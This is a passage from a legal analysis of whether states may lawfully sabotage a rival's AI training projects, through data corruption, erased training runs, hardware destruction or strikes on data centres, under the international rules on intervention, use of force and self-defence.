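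The leading case is again *Nicaragua*. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had used unlawful force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras. It also held that merely giving them money was intervention, though not force.

According to the Court, a prohibited intervention has two elements. First, it must bear on matters that each state may decide freely (its domaine réservé), such as its foreign policy and its political, economic, social and cultural system. Second, it must use coercion, which the Court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention but did not define. Nicaragua had also complained that the United States suspended aid, cut its quota for Nicaraguan sugar and imposed a trade embargo. The Court held, without giving reasons, that these measures did not breach the rule.

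Rule 66 of the Tallinn Manual applies the same prohibition to cyber operations. Neither the Manual nor the Court makes an exception for good motives. The UN General Assembly's Friendly Relations Declaration of 1970, on which the Court drew, provides that no state has the right to intervene "for any reason whatever". State A therefore cannot justify an intervention under this rule by showing that it acted for everyone's safety, including State B's.

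### Whether Firm B's research is State B's affair

Only states have a right against intervention. Pressure on a company counts as intervention if a foreign state uses it to coerce the company's government, but not otherwise. In all six cases, State A interferes with computers that Firm B uses, so State B has to explain how the interference affects one of its own choices.

Firm B, not State B, makes the business decisions about which model to train, when to start and how much to spend. State B decides whether companies may train such models, what safety rules they must follow, whether to subsidise them, and whether its armed forces will rely on what they produce. These are matters of industrial, technology and defence policy, over which international law leaves a state wide freedom. No general treaty limits how powerful a model a state may let its companies train.

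If a binding treaty set such a limit, State B would no longer be free to permit a run above it. On one view, coercing State B to comply would then fall outside the ban on intervention. The European Commission took this view when it drafted the EU's regulation on economic coercion, which defined wrongful coercion as pressure for something a state "is not internationally obliged to perform". The sabotage could still violate sovereignty or another rule. State A might also claim that State B already has a duty to stop projects that endanger other countries, but it would make that claim at its own risk. If the duty does not exist, or leaves State B some choice about how to fulfil it, the matter still falls within State B's domaine réservé.

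Lawyers disagree about how far the domaine réservé reaches into commerce. Moynihan's paper for Chatham House, the London policy institute, limits "inherently sovereign functions" to the core of state authority, such as foreign and military affairs, legislation, policing and the courts. It excludes commercial matters and even a state's regulation of what private citizens do. Since Moynihan defines intervention by reference to these functions, an ordinary commercial training run would seem to fall outside her test. Denmark also treats the matters protected from intervention as largely the same as those reserved to states under sovereignty. The Court's phrase "economic system" is wider, but it is a stretch to say wrecking one company's product interferes with an economic system.

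National AI strategies help State B's case. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* notes that China has publicly announced a strategy to become the leading AI power by 2030, and that maintaining dominance in technology is a key part of American policy towards China. A government that publishes such a plan has made a choice about its economy and often about its defence. If State A sabotages Firm B to defeat the plan, State B can argue that the real target was its policy.

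A strategy does not, however, turn every company's training run into state policy, since nearly any technology firm could claim a place in a plan to lead the world in AI. State B would have a better case if it had funded the run, reserved computing power for it, or ordered the finished model for its armed forces. Such evidence of close ties may also help State A argue that Firm B's conduct is State B's own. But that argument has to meet a different test, and State B can have a policy of supporting Firm B without directing its research. It can therefore complain of interference with the policy and still deny responsibility for the project.

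### Two readings of coercion

On the narrower reading, coercion means forcing a state into a choice it does not want to make. The Tallinn Manual describes coercion as an act designed "to force that State to act in an involuntary manner", or to refrain from acting. The Dutch government similarly describes it as compelling a state to act, or not to act, against its will. The usual pattern is a demand backed by a threat. In 2017, for example, Saudi Arabia and its allies gave Qatar thirteen demands, including closing the broadcaster Al Jazeera, while cutting off flights and trade.

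Qatar held out until its neighbours gave up, but that should not change the legal result. Caroline Krass, as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, argued that requiring coercion to succeed would penalise states with strong defences, since they could resist the pressure and would then have no right to complain of it. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* likewise quotes the Tallinn Manual as requiring only that the act have "the potential for compelling" the target state.

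On the wider reading, a state also coerces another when it takes away that state's control over a reserved matter, even if it demands nothing. Election tampering is the best example. A foreign agency that secretly changes the vote count makes no demand of the government, yet the states that have published views on cyber intervention broadly agree that some operations of this kind are unlawful. *Nicaragua* also fits this reading, because the Court found the funding of the contras unlawful without requiring an American ultimatum.

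Braverman, in *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a speech she gave as British attorney general in 2022, endorsed the wider reading. She accepted that forcing a state into a particular act is coercion, but said that the term also covers "depriving a State of its freedom of control" over matters it may decide freely. An operation could therefore be coercive even if nobody can point to a specific thing that the victim had to do or could not do. She then gave examples in four sectors:

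- **Energy:** stopping power stations from operating, or cutting the supply to homes, hospitals and banks.
- **Essential medical care:** disabling hospital computers or ambulance dispatch, or disrupting the supply of vaccines and essential medicines.
- **Economic stability:** disrupting tax collection, monetary policy, or the systems that support lending, saving and insurance across the economy.
- **Democratic processes:** changing the result of a vote count, or preventing voters from registering.

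Braverman's list does not include AI development or scientific research in general. She said the list was not exhaustive, but her examples concern services on which a population already depends, and a half-trained model provides no service. Her energy examples could matter to a government that follows the MAIM ladder, which includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centres. If the same plant also heats a city, State B's claim looks very much like one of her examples.

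Britain has a particular reason to want a broad definition. It rejects a separate rule of sovereignty, so an operation below the level of force must usually count as intervention before Britain can call it unlawful. Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, called Braverman's approach an expanded interpretation of an established rule, but its article *A Frontier Without Direction* called the speech a missed opportunity to clarify the British position on intervention. Braverman did leave the threshold vague, saying it depends on all the circumstances, including the operation's overall scale and effect.

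Other governments have used similar language. Australia refers to depriving a state of the ability to control or govern matters of an inherently sovereign nature, and Canada includes imposing an outcome on the state. Moynihan's position is somewhere between the two readings. She requires an act that deprives the state of its free will, but the act may aim to compel an outcome as well as conduct. This could cover a result that the attacker brings about on its own.

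The wider reading could easily cover too much. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China expressly to hamper China's ability to develop such technology. If coercion meant any serious setback to another state's technology policy, those controls might be unlawful intervention, a conclusion Washington and most of its allies would hardly accept. State B can answer that refusing to sell one's own goods is different from breaking into somebody else's computers. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on another rule to make the break-in wrongful, and Britain says no such rule exists in cyberspace.

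Intent and severity could both limit when sabotage counts as coercion. Several states require intent. Germany warns that the rule would otherwise be unduly broad, and New Zealand requires an intention to deprive the target state of control, although it would sometimes infer this from an operation's effects. Under a severity limit, tampering with one voting machine would not be treated like changing a national election result. Neither limit is settled law, and severity is particularly hard to measure for AI because nobody can say with much confidence how a model would have benefited the country without the sabotage.

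### Sabotage that nobody notices

A secret operation does not fit easily with the ordinary meaning of coercion. Wheatley, in *Election Hacking, the Rule of Sovereignty, and Deductive Reasoning*, explains that lawyers often think of coercion as making a victim knowingly act against its will, but a government is often unaware that anyone has hacked its systems. A state that does not know about the pressure cannot give in to it.

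On the forced-choice reading, silently corrupting a training set is probably not coercion. State B might argue that the sabotage changed its policy if its ministers saw the disappointing model, concluded that their AI programme had failed, and cancelled it, when they would have kept it had they known the facts. But this looks more like fraud than coercion. The ministers made a free decision on false information, and international law does not treat every deception of a government as intervention.

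Under the loss-of-control reading, a secret operation can still be coercive. Vote-tampering generally works because nobody notices it; a government that found out in time would recount the votes or hold another election. If coercion required the victim's knowledge, the most successful operations would be excused, and a lawful operation could become unlawful on the day the victim found the evidence. Both results would be odd. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts agreed that the victim need not know of the coercion, though some did not. The majority view seems right for election tampering, and there is no obvious reason to treat an AI programme differently if it falls within the domaine réservé at all.

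### Corn and Jensen on sabotaging Chinese AI

The legal study closest to the present question is *"Attacking" Big Data* (2023), by Gary Corn, who argued in 2017 that sovereignty is only a principle, and Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University. It examines whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations to impede China's AI development. Corn and Jensen are concerned with strategic competition rather than the danger that an AI system escapes control, but the legal analysis is much the same because motive does not affect whether an act is an intervention.

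They begin with the threat they see in China's AI programme and the advantage that mass data collection gives China in training models. Dependence on data is also a weakness. The Lieber Institute's summary of their chapter quotes a warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, that even small manipulations of data can change how an AI system behaves. American agencies might therefore corrupt the data or deny Chinese developers access to it.

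Next they place such operations in a history of peacetime sabotage. Their examples include the 1916 Black Tom explosion in New York harbour, in which German agents destroyed war supplies while the United States was still neutral, Cold War sabotage by both superpowers, and the more recent interference with Iran's nuclear sites. They argue that states have often used sabotage to weaken a rival or head off a threat without going to war.

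Corn and Jensen think corrupting data is unlikely to amount to a use of force, so the United States would not need to rely on self-defence. In their view, self-defence would almost never be available against AI research anyway. They also conclude that China's research is usually not an unlawful intervention against the United States, and so does not justify countermeasures. The operation therefore has to be lawful in itself, without being excused as self-defence or a countermeasure.

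That leaves the ban on intervention as the main obstacle. Coercion depends on the intended outcome, they argue, rather than on the act of corrupting the data. Whether the data is public or private may affect whether it falls within China's domaine réservé, but has little bearing on coercion. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive China of a protected prerogative, and otherwise may not be. They would judge each operation on its own facts, including the source of the data and its value at that stage of development, and they admit that there is little state practice to guide this judgment.

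Corn and Jensen conclude that no rule makes cyber sabotage unlawful as such, just as none does for espionage. They say some operations might be coercive intervention, but others that use "carefully crafted precision tools" might slow Chinese AI without crossing any legal threshold. They add that they do not advocate such operations.

Their conclusion depends first on a restrictive view of sovereignty, which the chapter reviews alongside the other rules. An operation that enters systems in China and alters data there is lawful only if sovereignty is not a rule or prohibits only more serious effects. An American official who acted on this part of the conclusion would therefore be relying on a minority view or on one answer to an unresolved question.

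Comparing sabotage with espionage does not remove the problem. Sabotage changes the target's systems, and although nearly every state spies, far fewer governments can be confident that they would carry out sabotage rather than suffer it. The historical examples of sabotage are also weak evidence of a legal right, since states mostly carried it out in secret.

The conclusion also requires a narrow view of coercion. Corn and Jensen's test includes depriving China of a "protected prerogative", which seems close to loss of control. They start from China's announced aim of leading the world in AI, and the operations are meant to impede progress toward that aim. If pursuing a national AI policy is a protected prerogative, it is hard to deny that an operation designed to defeat the policy is coercive. To avoid this result, they need to argue that China keeps its prerogative as long as it can choose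 its own policy, even if another state makes that policy less effective.

That distinction has some merit, since no state has a right to succeed in AI and rivals lawfully frustrate one another's industrial policies all the time. But the British examples also cover interference with a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A state whose tax systems have stopped working can still set any tax rate, but it cannot collect the money. If that is loss of control, then at some point so is disabling the means by which a state carries out its AI policy. Corn and Jensen may be right about small delays to private projects, but their conclusion becomes less secure the more an operation achieves its strategic purpose.

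### Three of the cases

In Case 2, State A corrupts the training data without anyone noticing, so State B is not forced into a choice. On the wider reading, State B has to show that State A took away its control over something it may decide freely. It probably cannot do this if Firm B was training a model to sell to advertisers. If the armed forces had commissioned the model as part of a defence plan, State B could argue that State A had secretly decided what military capability State B would have. That would be a strong argument on the domaine réservé, but State B would still have to prove that the corruption had a serious effect, when the result may look like an ordinary bad model.

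Case 3, the erased training run, is easier to discover because Firm B knows that it has lost the work, and its government may soon know too. But State A has demanded nothing, and State B can let the company start again. On the narrower reading, this is not coercion unless the circumstances make the damage a clear warning to stop. On the wider reading, delay can be enough, at least for some public functions, since Braverman gives a cyber operation that delays an election as a clear example of coercion. But an election is a sovereign act with a set date. If Firm B can repeat a commercial run within a few months, the loss is probably too small to count as coercion. If it was the only run in a national programme and State B cannot afford another, the case for calling the sabotage intervention is much stronger.

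State A would no doubt say that it meant to stop one company's project, not to influence State B's policy. That argument might work if State B had merely allowed the project. It is less convincing if State B had publicly made the project the centre of its AI strategy, because State A would almost certainly have known that stopping the project would defeat the strategy.

Case 5 has the most obvious public harm. When the cloud site goes down, hospital computers stop and banks cannot serve their customers. Both effects resemble Braverman's examples. Costa Rica similarly treats ransomware that cripples or interferes with a state's abilities as a prominent example of intervention. On the narrower reading, the outage still forces no particular choice on State B if State A makes no demand. On the wider reading, State B can rely on the disruption to hospitals and banks, and need not prove that Firm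 B's research relates to its domaine réservé.

The remaining difficulty is intent, because State A wanted to stop a training run and may have regretted the other effects. If intervention requires an intention to deprive State B of control over health care, State A can argue that it had none. That argument is weak if State A knew that hospitals relied on the site's shared computers, because it then can't credibly call the disruption to health care an accident. If State A did not know, the outcome is uncertain, and State B would do better to claim that the outage violated its sovereignty.

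### The open demand

Suppose State A now publicly demands that State B halt its AI programme, and erases Firm B's training run when State B refuses. The physical facts and motive are the same as in Case 3. But this operation is coercive even on the narrower reading, because State A is using harm to force a decision about State B's technology policy. Without the demand, the same operation might not be an intervention.

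A rule that condemned only sabotage preceded by an open demand would seem perverse, because it would reward a government for saying nothing. Unlike secret sabotage, an open demand gives State B a chance to negotiate, to explain that the project is safer than it seems, or to stop before it loses anything.

A demand adds a separate wrong, which is part of the answer. National blackmail laws work in much the same way. Telling a man's wife about his affair is usually not a crime, and neither is asking him for money, but threatening to tell her unless he pays often is. The threat takes away some of his freedom to decide, whatever happens to his property. State A's demand likewise puts pressure on State B's government, while silent sabotage only damages the project. Silent sabotage may still be unlawful as a violation of sovereignty, and on the wider reading it may also be intervention.

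The perverse result does follow for a government that rejects sovereignty as a rule and also reads coercion narrowly, because secret sabotage below the level of force would then escape both rules. Britain avoids much of this by reading coercion more widely, but its reading still doesn't cover operations too minor to deprive a state of control. Those operations can be coercive if they come with a demand. Damage to a single training run may be too small to deprive State B of control over its AI policy, but it may still be a serious threat if State A says it will do the same to every later run unless State B complies.

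State A might not have to carry out the sabotage. On the forced-choice reading, a sufficiently serious threat can be coercive by itself, even if it is a bluff, as long as State B reasonably believes it. How serious the threatened harm must be is unsettled. Some would count any harm that is itself unlawful, others look to severity, and the most cautious would count mainly force and support for armed groups. A threat to destroy hardware would satisfy more of these tests than a threat to delete files.

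This is awkward for MAIM, which deters only if governments expect sabotage. Rivals can create that expectation most clearly by announcing what they will do. An announcement that amounts to "halt your programme or we will sabotage it" attaches a threat to a demand about a matter that State B may at present decide freely. A government that kept the capability for sabotage without tying it to a demand would be on safer legal ground, but it would give its rivals a less definite reason to stop.

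## The use of force: from lost data to destroyed hardware

The most serious complaint State B could make is that State A used force against it. For this complaint, State B would not have to show that sovereignty is a rule or that State A coerced it. If the force was grave enough, State B could also respond with force. But most ways of sabotaging an AI project do not damage buildings or injure staff, and it is not obvious that they count as force.

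Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires every member to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other manner inconsistent with the UN's purposes. The last phrase makes it hard for State A to defend using force against State B on the ground that it seeks only to stop one training run, not to take territory or replace the government. Force is lawful if the state where it happens consents, if the Security Council authorises it, or if it is self-defence. The Charter has no separate exception for stopping a dangerous technology.

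"Force" here means armed force. According to CCDCOE's *Use of force*, a page of the Cyber Law Toolkit, the Charter's drafters expressly rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, even though economic and political pressure can also threaten a state's security. But the International Court of Justice held in its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion (1996) that the ban applies whatever weapons a state uses. Software can therefore be a means of force if its effects are similar enough to those of armed force.

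### The scale-and-effects test

Rule 68 of the Tallinn Manual's second edition applies the Charter's ban on force to cyber operations. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects", meaning the amount and kind of harm, are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as force. The Manual takes the phrase from *Nicaragua*, where the Court used it to decide whether an attack was grave enough to permit self-defence.

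*Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024) found that no state objects to the borrowed test and that a growing number expressly adopt it, including Canada, Germany and Ireland. (*Jus ad bellum* is the law on when states may resort to force.) Schmitt directed the Manual and so has an interest in its success, but the national positions support this finding. Harold Koh, then the US State Department's legal adviser, gave the plainest version of the test in 2012, when he said that a cyberattack is a use of force if it does the kind of physical damage that a bomb or missile would do.

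On this test, a missile strike on the data centre (Case 6) is force and copying the weights (Case 1) is not. Corrupting training data (Case 2) is probably not force either, as Corn and Jensen argue, but it could be if State A knows what the model is for. Australia's test includes the indirect consequences that an attacker intends or could reasonably expect. If Firm B is building a model to control trains, and State A corrupts it in a way likely to cause a collision, the operation looks much more like force. How close the causal link must be is unsettled. *International Law and Cyberspace*, a lecture Visek (2024) gave as the State Department's acting legal adviser, lists this among the open questions.

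### Scoring an erased training run and ruined hardware

Cases 3 and 4 are harder, and the Manual offers eight factors for assessing them. The experts meant these factors to predict what governments would consider when deciding whether to call an operation a use of force, so they are not a legal definition. Denmark calls them useful reference points but notes that few states have endorsed them publicly. Other governments choose from the list or add to it, as France does by including the nature of the target.

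| Factor | What it measures | Case 3: training run erased | Case 4: hardware ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much harm there is, and of what kind | Lost work and money, no physical damage | Physical destruction, possibly a lot of it |
| Immediacy | How soon the harm appears | At once | Perhaps over weeks or months |
| Directness | How closely the harm follows from the act | Very closely | Closely, unless the equipment was already failing |
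| Invasiveness | How far the operation intrudes into the target's systems | Far | Far |
| Measurability | How easily State B can put a figure on the harm | Easy for the money spent, hard for the lost model's value | Easy |
| Military character | How closely the operation is linked to the armed forces | Depends on which agency carries it out | Depends on which agency carries it out |
| State involvement | How large a part the state played | State A did it | State A did it |
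| Presumptive legality | Whether the act resembles things that the law generally permits, such as spying or economic pressure | Somewhat, as the harm is economic | Hardly |

The eight factors do not have equal weight. Severity is the only one that can decide the matter alone, as Schmitt and Pakkam explain, while the others matter mostly when severity leaves the answer in doubt. Simply adding up the scores might therefore make Case 3 and Case 4 look about equally likely to be force, because Case 3 scores at least as high as Case 4 on five factors, and higher on immediacy.

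The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, a briefing for the US Congress, describes severity in similar terms. Physical harm to people or property is enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, and minor inconvenience is not. Between these two, the more an operation affects critical national interests, the more likely it is to be a use of force. Immediacy matters because harm that develops slowly leaves states time to settle the dispute peacefully.

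Judged by its severity, Case 4 is therefore a use of force if State A destroys enough equipment. Governments speak of "significant destruction" or extensive damage, so burning out a few processors would probably not qualify, although State B could still call it a violation of its sovereignty. Destroying most of a large computing cluster very likely would qualify. No government has said where the threshold lies between these extremes.

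Severity also decides Case 3, but here it weighs against calling the operation a use of force. Erasing the run is immediate, direct and deeply invasive, but so is deleting a company's payroll records, and few people would call that force. Case 3 would be a use of force only if loss of data or money counted as severe harm in itself.

As with State B's territorial sovereignty, it matters little that Firm B is privately owned. Iran's armed forces expressly extend the ban on the use of force to attacks on privately owned vital national infrastructure, though they are referring to operations that cause widespread and grave damage.

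### Stuxnet

The closest precedent for Case 4 is Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, until many of them failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts usually estimate that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges, and nobody is known to have died.

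The first edition of the Tallinn Manual treats Stuxnet as a use of force, but its experts disagreed about whether it was also an armed attack. Some thought it was, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against an imminent attack. Stuxnet would have scored poorly on immediacy because it did its damage gradually and in secret, but it still counted as force because it broke machines. The same reasoning would apply if State A made Firm B's processors wear out early over several months.

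Governments have been much more reserved than the experts. Corn and Jensen point out that many people argue Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state, including Iran, has publicly said so. Brazil stated more broadly in 2021 that, as far as was generally understood, no state had ever claimed that a cyberattack violated the ban on force.

The legal case against ruining Firm B's hardware therefore rests on expert opinion and on general statements about what governments would count as force. Governments have had at least one good opportunity to apply those statements to a real case and stayed silent. Their silence doesn't show that they think such operations are lawful. Iran may have wanted to hide how much damage it had suffered, or to avoid demands at home for a military response.

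### Harm without physical damage

It is disputed whether an operation that breaks nothing can be a use of force. Those who think it can may cite *Nicaragua*, where the Court counted arming and training the contras as force, although neither act itself destroys anything. The Tallinn experts concluded that a use of force need not directly cause physical damage, but said they could not draw a definite line because there was too little state practice.

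Several governments would count some operations of this kind:

- **France** does not rule out calling an operation force when it has no physical effects. It would consider the circumstances, including whether the attacker was military, how far it intruded, what it intended and what it targeted. One of its examples is breaking into military systems to weaken French defence.
- **The Netherlands** says that it cannot at present rule out that an operation with a "very serious financial or economic impact" is force.
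- **Norway** goes further. It says that digital sabotage of a state's financial and banking system may be force, and so may other operations that cause widespread economic effects and destabilisation.
- **Denmark** would consider an operation that makes a state's financial system malfunction and so causes significant economic damage.
- **Ireland** is concerned with function rather than money, and would include significant impairment of critical infrastructure.

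Costa Rica would probably also treat permanently disabling the operating systems that run an electrical grid or a water plant as a use of force. Italy calls loss of function a controversial ground for finding a use of force, but thinks it could be justified because modern societies depend on computers for essential services. According to ComplexDiscovery, many NATO members would take severe non-physical harm into account.

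Other governments describe force in physical terms. The United States refers to death, injury and significant destruction. Israel refers to physical damage, injury or death, but says there may be room to examine other operations as practice develops. Brazil requires an impact similar to that of a kinetic attack and advises caution about such comparisons. None of the three says that economic harm can never be force, and it is hard to find a government that does. An August 2026 opinion article in The National, an Emirati newspaper, states that view most firmly. It argues that financial damage, "however costly", cannot justify a military response, and that a strict reading of Article 2(4) is weaker states' best protection against stronger ones. It also reports that, after objections, a UN working group cut a sentence from its July 2025 report on when a cyber operation becomes force.

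### A $300 million training run

Suppose State A erases a training run that cost Firm B $300 million, but every machine still works. The loss could ruin the company. But the governments that would count economic harm towards a use of force mostly describe damage to a whole country. Norway requires widespread effects, and Denmark refers to the financial system. The Dutch text doesn't say who must suffer the impact, but "very serious" is a high standard for a state. In an economy of a trillion dollars a year, $300 million is 0.03 per cent of output.

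Loss of function does not help State B much either. Ireland and Costa Rica are concerned with infrastructure that people already depend on, and nobody depends on a model that is still in training. Firm B can restart the run as soon as its computers are secure. State B would have a better claim if State A had left the computers permanently unusable, even with no visible damage, because that would be closer to destroying hardware than to erasing data.

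State B's best argument would be that the model had a military purpose. If the armed forces had commissioned it, State B could compare the erasure to the French example of an operation that weakens a country's defence. The price of the run would then matter less than what the armed forces had lost. State A's own reasons might support this argument, because a government that says a model would have changed the balance of power can't easily call its destruction minor. But the French example concerns a break-in to military systems, so the argument would still extend the French text some way beyond it, and most other governments have said nothing comparable.

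So erasing the run is probably not a use of force, even though ruining equipment worth far less could be. In *The Illusion of Sovereignty* (2026), Mykhailo Andreichyn and Serhii Demediuk, a former deputy secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council, argue that this kind of distinction helps aggressors. If only operations resembling a physical strike count, they argue, an attacker can stay below the threshold and still do cumulative damage that threatens a state's survival. They cite the hidden access points that Russia planted in Ukrainian systems from 2014 and used when it invaded in 2022.

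A known threshold for the use of force does let attackers judge how much they can do. But lowering it would let more governments claim that somebody had used force against them, and some would use the claim to justify force of their own. Physical damage is a crude measure of harm, but outsiders can usually check it, whereas a state could put almost any value on an unfinished model. An operation below the threshold may still be unlawful because it violates sovereignty or the ban on intervention.

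### The gap between force and armed attack

State A's use of force does not always entitle State B to use force in return. Article 51 of the Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and in *Nicaragua* the Court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks. Most governments that have addressed the point in their cyber positions follow the Court. On their view, if State A breaks Article 2(4) without committing an armed attack, State B must respond without force, for example through sanctions or the Security Council.

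The United States denies that there is a gap between a use of force and an armed attack. Visek noted in April 2024 that many states distinguish between the two, "although notably not the United States". According to the Defense Department's law of war manual, the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this view of cyber operations, and they call the American position an outlier.

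An article in Just Security gives two arguments for the American view. First, a state that can respond with force to a small use of force, for instance by using a cyber operation to disrupt another state's missile tests, may prevent a larger conflict and gain time for diplomacy. Second, if the law allows no forcible response to small uses of force, governments will be tempted to stretch the meaning of "armed attack" to cover them. The article adds that these arguments may matter less for the United States, which has more ways than most countries to respond without force.

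Finland defends the gap by arguing that the Charter's purpose is to prevent armed conflict from escalating. This argument is strong for sabotage of AI, because State B may be unsure who damaged its hardware and may suspect the rival it fears most. A rule that keeps it from responding with force unless the damage is very grave reduces the harm from a wrong guess. The American view would also be considerably more dangerous if Washington combined it with the Norwegian or Danish view of economic harm, because a state could then respond to a financial loss with missiles. The American test's emphasis on physical destruction makes this less likely.

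### When State B may respond with force

**Case 4, ruined hardware.** On the majority view, State B may respond with force only if the damage is grave enough to be an armed attack. CCDCOE's *Self defence* says the clear cases are those that kill or seriously injure a number of people, or significantly damage property. A few broken racks are not enough, but the loss of an entire data centre might be. The Tallinn experts' disagreement over Stuxnet suggests that even destroying a thousand machines may not clearly be an armed attack. On the American view, State B may respond with force to any damage serious enough to count as a use of force. If the American government ruined a foreign developer's hardware, then by its own reading of the law, that developer's state would normally have a right to respond with force.

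The right of self-defence is limited on either view. Force must be necessary to stop or prevent an attack, and no greater than the defence requires. It need not take the same form as the attack, so a missile can be a lawful response to a sufficiently grave cyberattack. But State B may have no attack left to stop if it discovers the sabotage months after the last machine failed and has already removed the software responsible.

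State B might instead argue that the sabotage is part of a continuing campaign. France, Singapore and NATO accept that several smaller cyberattacks can together amount to an armed attack, though France and Singapore specify that the attackers must be the same or acting together. The article in The National objects that no court has endorsed this approach and that it would give states a pretext for retaliation. But if State A ruins each new cluster Firm B builds, it would be strange to judge each incident separately.

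**Case 5, the shared cloud site.** This case resembles the power grid attack in CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, where a state's intelligence service cuts off electricity to tens of thousands of homes, in many cases for days, without damaging anything or injuring anyone. The Toolkit calls it doubtful that this is force and even less likely that it is an armed attack, though some of the Tallinn experts would include severe but non-destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. Singapore would too, if the outage was sustained and long-term.

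A short outage at the cloud site would therefore not entitle State B to use force. That could change if patients died because a hospital lost its computers, since State B could then argue that State A had caused physical harm. It would have to show that the outage was a close enough cause of the deaths, or, in the wording of the American position, that the activity "proximately" caused them. This would be harder to prove if the hospital had working backup systems than if State A knew it had none.

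**Case 6, the missile or drone strike.** This is the clearest case. State A has used conventional weapons on State B's territory, and if it has wrecked the site or killed people, the strike is almost certainly an armed attack. State B may then respond with necessary and proportionate force and may ask allies for help. Striking an empty building at night would not change this, because the destruction of a large data centre is grave by itself. State A's only real defence would be that it had a lawful ground for the strike.

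### Announcing that the strikes will come

Article 2(4) bans threatening force as well as using it. The International Court of Justice said in its *Nuclear Weapons* opinion that declaring a readiness to use force is lawful if using it in the stated circumstances would be lawful, and unlawful otherwise. A state may therefore announce that it will defend itself if attacked, but not that it will bomb a neighbour for refusing to change its laws.

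Suppose State A announces that it will destroy any data centre in State B that trains a model above a certain size. This closely fits Japan's description of a threat of force, in which a state indicates that it will use force unless another state accepts its arguments or demands. The announcement's legality depends on whether the strike would be lawful. Training a large model is not normally an armed attack, so the strike would ordinarily be unlawful, and the announcement would breach Article 2(4) even if State A never attacked.

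State A can justify threatening to sabotage AI projects by comparison with nuclear deterrence only if it can show that the research would itself give it a right to use force. Nuclear powers have threatened each other for decades, and the Court did not declare nuclear deterrence unlawful as such. But a nuclear power usually threatens to respond to an attack, which self-defence may permit, whereas State A is threatening to respond to research.

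The wording of the policy also matters. Finland says that threatening a cyberattack comparable to force could violate the Charter if the threat is "sufficiently precise" and directed against another state. An ultimatum that names State B and a particular site would meet that standard, but a general statement that State A will not tolerate uncontrolled superintelligence probably would not. Merely possessing missiles that could reach a data centre is not a threat either. In *Nicaragua*, the Court was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near the Nicaraguan border amounted to a threat of force.

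If State A threatens only to erase the training run, it does not threaten force, because the erasure would probably not be force. The same is true of a threat to copy the weights or, usually, to corrupt the data. Such a threat can still be unlawful intervention if State A uses it to make State B change its policy, but it does not break Article 2(4). A threat to destroy hardware on a large scale is a threat of force, because the destruction would be force even if State A used only software.

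A government that wants to deter a rival's AI project without threatening force would therefore have to make clear that it means only operations below that level. This makes deterrence harder, because deterrence often relies on leaving the other side unsure how far a response might go. "We will stop this project by whatever means are necessary" may frighten State B more than a promise to delete files, but it also lets State B argue that the threat includes missiles.

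## Self-defence and war: when force against an AI facility may be lawful

If State A bombs Firm B's data centre, or uses software to ruin enough hardware to count as force, it needs a lawful ground. State B is unlikely to consent, which leaves self-defence and authorisation by the UN Security Council. Governments nearly always claim self-defence because a state can invoke it without anyone else's agreement. That claim is difficult for State A to make because the project it fears has not yet harmed anybody.

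### Acting before an attack

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that uses force in self-defence must report to the Security Council immediately, and its right lasts only until the Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. The article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, many of them in the Non-Aligned Movement, read those words literally, which means a state may use force only after an attack has begun. Others, including the United States and Britain, argue that by calling the right "inherent", the article preserved an older customary right to act against an attack that is about to happen. The International Court of Justice has never settled the question, and left it open in *Nicaragua* because neither side had raised it.

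The usual authority for the older right is the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837 a British force crossed the Niagara River at night and seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. The British set it on fire, sent it drifting towards the falls and called this self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the British force had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

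Webster wrote a century before the Charter, when states could lawfully go to war for almost any reason, but lawyers still use his formula. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on it in 1946 in rejecting the claim that Germany had invaded Norway to prevent an Allied landing.

Webster's wording suggests that an imminent attack is hours away at most. Many governments now think that too strict, because a missile or a cyberattack may come without warning. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts preferred to ask whether the victim was about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. On their view, the attack can still be some way off, but the enemy must have clearly committed itself to carrying it out.

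In a preventive war, one state attacks another that has made no such commitment, because it fears what the other may do once it is stronger. In 2004, a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General after the invasion of Iraq accepted that a state may act alone against an imminent attack, but advised a state that fears a more distant one to take its evidence to the Security Council. The panel wrote of unilateral preventive action that "allowing one to so act is to allow all".

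### The argument for striking a dangerous project

To justify destroying Firm B's data centre in self-defence, State A needs all of these premises:

1. The project will lead to an armed attack on State A.
2. The attack will be attributable to State B.
3. The attack is imminent.
4. Force is the last chance to prevent it.
5. The strike does no more than defence requires.

If State B builds a superintelligent system and keeps control of it, the fear behind MAIM is that State B will dominate its rivals. It could do so without attacking them, for example by becoming enormously rich or building defences that make their missiles useless. So even if State A thinks it obvious that the system would lead to an attack, it would need evidence that State B intends to use grave force. The project itself is weak evidence, because states may lawfully acquire dangerous capabilities. In *Nicaragua* the Court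 held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. Corn and Jensen likewise think that self-defence is almost never available against AI research.

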